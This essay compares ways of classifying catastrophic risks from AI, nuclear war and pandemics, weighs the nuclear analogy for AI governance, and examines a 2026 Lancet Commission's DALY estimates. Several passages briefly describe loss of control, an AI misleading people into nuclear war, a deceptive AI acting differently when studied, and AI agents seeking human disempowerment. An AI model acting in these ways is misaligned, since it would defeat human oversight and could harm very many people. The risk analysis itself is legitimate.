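If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed a billion people, analysts could count the deaths under AI or under pandemics. Similarly, if a nuclear war began because an AI system gave a false warning, they could count the deaths under AI or under nuclear war.

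RAND (2024), in its assessment for the US government, put pandemics from synthetic biology in the pandemic category. Other writers classify catastrophes by the role AI plays. Axios divides AI catastrophes into those where people turn AI into a weapon and those where they lose control of it, and includes biological weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists misuse, loss of control and war between great powers as the main AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example in which a superintelligent AI makes a biological weapon. It classifies the AI as the hazard and the weapon as only part of the event that follows.

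The risks from AI and nuclear war may overlap heavily. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which military AI could affect the risk of nuclear escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call nuclear instability an underrepresented AI risk. If AI helped a country locate its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fear a surprise attack and launch first in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear power might let AI make launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, but point out that even groundless fears can make a government quick to launch.

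The following probabilities are invented. They divide the chance of a catastrophe this century among six routes. For simplicity, at most one of the six can happen.

| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over without using nuclear weapons or a pathogen | 1% |
| AI releases a pathogen on its own initiative | 2% |
| People make a pathogen with AI's help | 1% |
| A pandemic in which AI plays no part | 1% |
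| People start a nuclear war because an AI system misleads them | 1% |
| A nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 4% |

The total is 10 per cent however an analyst groups the routes, as long as each counts once. The ranking depends on the grouping.

| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the weapon | 1% | 5% | 4% | 10% |
| Go by who decided to act | 3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
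| Put everything AI contributed to under AI | 5% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Use every heading that applies | 5% | 5% | 4% | 14% |

AI ranks last if catastrophes are classified by the weapon used, second if they are classified by who or what decided to use it, and first if any contribution from AI is enough. The third rule makes the total four percentage points too high because it counts some catastrophes twice. Someone could make part of this mistake without noticing by combining one writer's estimate for AI, which includes misuse, with another's estimate for pandemics, which includes every engineered disease.

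The most useful classification rule depends on the decision. A health ministry planning vaccines should classify catastrophes by weapon, since it has to treat the sick whoever made the virus. A government deciding whether to restrict AI should look at what AI contributes, but it can't assume that a restriction would remove the full 5 per cent. If half the people who would make a pathogen with AI's help could have made one without it, denying that help lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 1. Estimating how much each measure reduces the risk from each route is safer than arguing about which heading a catastrophe belongs under. Faster vaccine production could reduce deaths in all three kinds of pandemic, while a ban on AI in nuclear warning systems would affect only one route.

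### Differences between the hazards

People also compare AI with nuclear weapons when deciding how to govern AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many proposals copy nuclear institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Critics reply that the technologies are too different.

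The most important difference for extinction is that an AI system may act against people on its own initiative. Warheads can't plan, and viruses can evolve around immunity but can't anticipate what doctors will do next. Rendall and colleagues argue that past arms races carried a danger of losing to a rival or provoking a war, but that an AI race adds the danger of losing control to the technology. A country could therefore win an AI race and still be destroyed by the technology.

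Nuclear strategy may help less with this danger than with the others. According to Hatz, Hendrycks and co-authors have adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the AI infrastructure needed for it. The threat might restrain a government that feared losing its data centres, but it would do little about a system that had already escaped control. Attacks on data centres could also start a war.

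AI also differs in what people would give up for safety. Preventing every pandemic would sacrifice nothing, and eliminating nuclear weapons would sacrifice only whatever protection they provide. Stopping AI development might mean losing new medicines and much economic growth, which Vermeer counts as a reason against shutting it down. These losses would matter, but nuclear technology and biology also have peaceful uses, and governments license nuclear power stations and regulate drugs and aircraft without banning them. Several works in Hatz's review use those industries as models for regulating AI, for example by requiring developers to show that risks are below a set level. The benefits of AI are therefore a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against strict licensing.

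Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development. Knowledge of AI also spreads more easily. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the two technologies' consequences but notes that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while people can copy a released AI model cheaply. A company is in some ways easier to control than a foreign state, because its own government can fine it or revoke its licence. That advantage disappears if the company publishes a dangerous model or moves abroad.

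Advanced AI needs physical equipment, and the supply chain for its chips is concentrated in a few places. Some researchers want governments to control chips in the way they control uranium. Krueger would get rid of the most advanced chips and the factories that make them if no less drastic measure would stop superintelligence. Others quoted by Hatz warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that controlling them is too late once a trained model is circulating. Chip controls could therefore be much better at slowing the training of new systems than at containing existing ones.

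There is also no agreed test of whether an AI system is dangerous. Inspectors can count missiles and measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems are hard to count and that tests of their abilities are imprecise, so two rivals may both believe they are ahead. In Krueger's view, the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Health officials have a similar problem with a new virus, whose lethality may be unclear for months. But a deceptive AI system, unlike a virus, might behave differently because someone is studying it.

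Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that verifying AI treaties could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. This would help them detect a forbidden training run, but not determine whether a permitted system was safe.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows which policies have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to use the comparison as a source of ideas, but they are not evidence that the dangers are equally large. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no analogy is exact, but justifies this one partly by saying that the risks are comparable and existential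 in scale. Someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone has no reason to accept that premise.

Critics also contrast the dispute about AI with the international alarm that followed Hiroshima, but that alarm came after the bomb had destroyed a city. Between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Leó Szilárd and others had to argue from theory about a weapon nobody had built. Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their research secret, but he had limited success at best, according to a study by Katja Grace that Hatz cites.

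Agreement that nuclear weapons were dangerous was not enough to bring them under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed only in 1968, by which time each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

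## A comparison in years of healthy life: the Lancet Commission of 2026

In October 2026 a commission of 35 specialists compared AI and nuclear war with obesity, smoking and poor schooling using a single unit, the year of healthy life. The medical journal *The Lancet* published their report, which they presented at the World Health Summit in Berlin. They named 17 catastrophic threats to health before 2100 and judged that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction.

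Christopher Murray chaired the Commission with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund. Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. When IHME (2022) announced the project, its first list of threats included pandemics, climate change, conflict and obesity but not AI. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a later podcast episode from the think tank CSIS, describes malicious use of AI as a "wildcard" that the Commission had to consider.

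### The measure and the threshold

A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two.

For each threat, the Commission described a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, and calculated how many more DALYs people would lose between 2025 and 2100 in the worst than in the best. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the difference "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, where "amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss.

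The Commission used a different quantity to decide which threats were catastrophic. According to El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear*, a threat normally had to cause more than a billion DALYs by 2100 in the *reference scenario*, in which current trends continue. Suppose, for illustration, that smoking would cause 12 billion DALYs in the worst future, 7 billion in the best and 10 billion on current trends. Smoking would count as catastrophic because 10 billion is above the threshold, but the Commission would report the gap of 5 billion between the worst and best futures.

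A billion DALYs is about twice the burden of the Covid-19 pandemic. If each victim loses 40 years, 25 million deaths would reach that total, which is more than Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure of 10 million but far less than a tenth of humanity. The deaths could also be spread over the whole period, at about 330,000 a year, so smoking and air pollution qualify. Gradual harm from AI could also qualify, as long as it made people ill or killed them.

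Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the Commission left out coronary heart disease and several cancers because governments already give them a lot of attention and money. The list is therefore not simply one of the largest causes of ill health.

### A separate tier for extinction

Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* describes a pyramid of four tiers. Nuclear war and malicious AI are at the top, as threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. The second tier contains the other 15 catastrophic threats, the third contains 99 diseases and risks that would each cause more than 500 million DALYs, and the fourth contains everything else the Commission examined.

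The two threats at the top qualified because they could cause human extinction, so they did not have to pass the test of a billion DALYs on current trends. The Commission excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes, although they could also kill everyone, because they are unlikely this century and governments can do little about them. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because it thought the subject was at too early a stage.

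The second tier includes "naturally occurring pandemics not enabled by AI". A pandemic that terrorists start with an AI model's help therefore belongs with the extinction threats, while a new influenza from poultry does not. This division makes sense if the tiers rank threats by their worst case, since people might design a disease worse than any natural one. But neither label covers a pathogen that people engineer without AI, which would be just as unnatural.

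### The figures

Europa Press's *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives the preventable losses for six of the threats. According to the Hungarian news site Origo, the Commission expects the world to lose 246 billion DALYs to illness and injury by 2100 on current trends. The last column shows each preventable loss divided by that total.

| Threat | Preventable DALYs | Compared with the expected total |
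|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | 9.4% |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 6.5% |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 5.6% |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion | 4.2% |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 billion | 3.8% |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 0.8% |

The climate figure is the difference in years of healthy life between warming of 1.8°C and 4.4°C. It is probably too low, because it leaves out drought, displacement and other harms that are hard to measure.

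CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the potential loss from AI as "about the same" as the loss from obesity, but the figure for obesity is more than twice the figure for AI. The Commission did not intend the numbers as a ranking. They also cannot be added together, because a person who is poor, badly educated and obese would count under all three headings.

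The figures also leave out the cost of prevention. If $10 billion spent on AI safety achieved 1 per cent of the possible reduction, it would save 104 million DALYs at about $96 each, close to the $100 that Thorstad takes as a benchmark for good health programmes. The larger figure for obesity, 23.1 billion DALYs against 10.4 billion, doesn't show that the money would be better spent there, because that depends on what policies against obesity cost.

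### How the Commission reached the AI figure

Researchers can project the effects of obesity from decades of data on weight and disease. They have no such data for AI because, in the report's words, "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened. The Commission therefore asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the risk, and CNN reports that it found "wide divergence" in their answers.

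Whether AI appears to threaten health more than climate change does depends on which forecasters one believes. If extinction takes 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, the 3 per cent risk that AI specialists gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament implies an expected loss of 9.6 billion DALYs, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies 1.2 billion. The first figure is close to the Commission's estimate for AI, while the second is below its estimate for climate change.

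The Commission had slightly more evidence for nuclear war. It counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. These counts give some indication of how often a war might start by mistake, but the Commission thinks international crises are the greater danger, and it had to rely on expert judgement here as well.

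"Malicious use" is a misleading name for what the forecasters considered, because only the first of their three routes to harm clearly requires a malicious person. In that route, someone uses AI to create new pathogens or biological weapons. In the second, a series of failures spreads through hospitals, essential services or security systems that depend on AI. In the third, people lose control of AI agents, which might adopt subgoals that lead them to seek "human disempowerment or elimination". A reader who took the name literally might think that the 10.4 billion DALYs covered only crimes that people commit with AI, and mistakenly add a further sum for an AI takeover.

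The boundary with nuclear war is also unclear. According to Common Dreams, the report lists autonomous nuclear weapons as a malicious use of AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI as a cause of nuclear war. The same war could count toward both figures, which is another reason not to add them.

The Commission acknowledges that its projections depend on the scenarios it chose, the quality of its data and its ability to foresee technological and political change. It plans regular updates, which are likely to matter more for AI than for smoking because a single serious incident could change the forecasters' minds.

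### Why 3 per cent is not the chance of extinction

At 40 years per death, extinction would amount to 320 billion DALYs. The Commission's 10.4 billion is about 3 per cent of that. Many different beliefs lead to the same number, so the figure does not show that the Commission puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent. The examples below are invented, and assume that every victim loses 40 years.

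| Change from the worst future to the best | DALYs saved |
|---|---|
| The chance of extinction falls from 3.25% to zero | 10.4 billion |
| The chance of extinction falls from 10% to 6.75% | 10.4 billion |
| Extinction is impossible, and the chance of an epidemic that kills 1 billion people falls from 36% to 10% | 10.4 billion |
| The chance of extinction falls by 1 point, and the chance of the epidemic by 18 points | 10.4 billion |

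The Commission's figure covers only the danger that policy could remove, so the whole danger may be much larger. The figure also includes disasters that leave survivors. The forecaster in the third row thinks extinction is impossible, though a reader might infer a 3 per cent chance of it from that row.

The figure of 320 billion is itself an assumption made for convenience. The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear war would save 133 million lives in expectation and avert the 9.35 billion DALYs, which is about 70 DALYs per death. Some of these DALYs presumably come from hunger and illness among survivors, and DALY calculations often measure the years lost to a death against a long ideal lifespan instead of the victim's actual life expectancy. At 70 DALYs per death, extinction would amount to 560 billion DALYs, and 10.4 billion would be less than 2 per cent of that.

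The figures for obesity and AI also differ in kind. Handling obesity as well as the best scenario assumes might save about 23 billion DALYs compared with the worst scenario. The Commission's figure for AI, a loss of about 10 billion, is a probability-weighted average over futures in which little or nothing happens and futures in which hundreds of billions of years of life are lost, and hardly anyone expects the actual loss to be close to that average.

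### What a total of lost health leaves out

The Commission does not count deaths or illness after 2100. A policy that delayed human extinction from 2095 to 2105 would therefore appear to prevent it. The cut-off suits health planning, since nobody can forecast rates of high blood pressure in 2300, but it excludes the future people who account for nearly all the loss from extinction on the total view.

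The total also falls when fewer people are born. El Espectador reports that better education could reduce the burden partly by lowering rates of disease and partly by changing fertility, which alters the size of the population. Origo explains that education slows population growth. People who are never born cannot fall ill, so they add no DALYs to the total, and the healthy years they would have enjoyed do not count as a loss. Benatar uses the same asymmetry to argue for extinction, although the Commission adopted it only as part of a standard health statistic.

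Taken to its limit, the feature has a strange result. On current trends, the world will lose about 3.2 billion DALYs a year, if the 246 billion are spread evenly. If everyone died at the end of 2035, the world would lose 320 billion DALYs but avoid the next 65 years of illness and injury, which would have totalled about 210 billion. An analyst who simply compared the two totals would find the end of humanity only about 110 billion DALYs worse than its survival. If everyone instead stopped having children and lived out their lives in good health, the total would be lower than if humanity continued.

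Health researchers can avoid the problem in ordinary cases by dividing the loss by the population. According to the Global Burden of Disease study's *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the number of DALYs lost worldwide has risen to 2.8 billion a year, but the rate adjusted for population growth and ageing has fallen. The falling rate shows that people are getting healthier even as their number grows. A rate can't measure extinction, because there would be no population left to divide by.

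### Regions and peoples

The world totals combine regions that differ greatly. Obesity is the greatest preventable threat in every major region except sub-Saharan Africa, where low educational attainment causes a greater loss of healthy life. Sub-Saharan Africa would also suffer about 70 per cent of the preventable losses from a collapse in international health aid. Health ministers in Nigeria and Germany could therefore both accept the Commission's work and reasonably choose different priorities. Famine after a nuclear war would reach every region, including those far from the fighting.

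DALYs have one advantage over the money thresholds in American state laws, because a year of healthy life counts the same wherever someone lives. But a small group still adds very little to the total. If AI caused the deaths of all 10,000 members of a people, as in outcome E, the loss would be about 400,000 DALYs, or 0.04 per cent of the Commission's threshold. The Commission broke down its projections by country, age and sex, so they would not show the loss of a people who make up a tiny part of one country.

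### Why the sum needed a tier above it

The report says that extinction risks deserve special attention even when its central estimates for them are lower than for other threats. The six imagined outcomes show why a DALY total alone could not justify this. Each death in the table counts as 40 lost years, and outcome E has 10,000 people.

| Outcome | DALYs lost | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Everyone dies, and unconscious machines carry on | 320 billion | Yes |
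| B. Everyone dies, and conscious machines flourish | 320 billion | Yes |
| C. Ninety-nine per cent die, and the rest recover | 317 billion, plus the survivors' injuries and illness | No |
| D. Nobody dies, but people permanently lose control | None | No |
| E. One people perishes | 400,000 | No |
| F. An incident kills 60 people | 2,400 | No |

The totals for outcomes A and C differ by only about 1 per cent, so a commission that used only the totals would have to treat the two outcomes as roughly equal. The top tier lets the Commission give weight to permanence, but that choice does not follow from the health data. Someone with a strict person-affecting view could accept every figure in the report and still see no need for the tier.

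The tier makes no difference to outcome D. The report names disempowerment as something an AI system might seek, but the Commission's method would count the loss of control only if it made people ill or shortened their lives. If people stayed healthy under machines they could never overrule, no DALYs would be lost and humanity would not be extinct. If the machines provided excellent medical care, D could even appear as an improvement in health.
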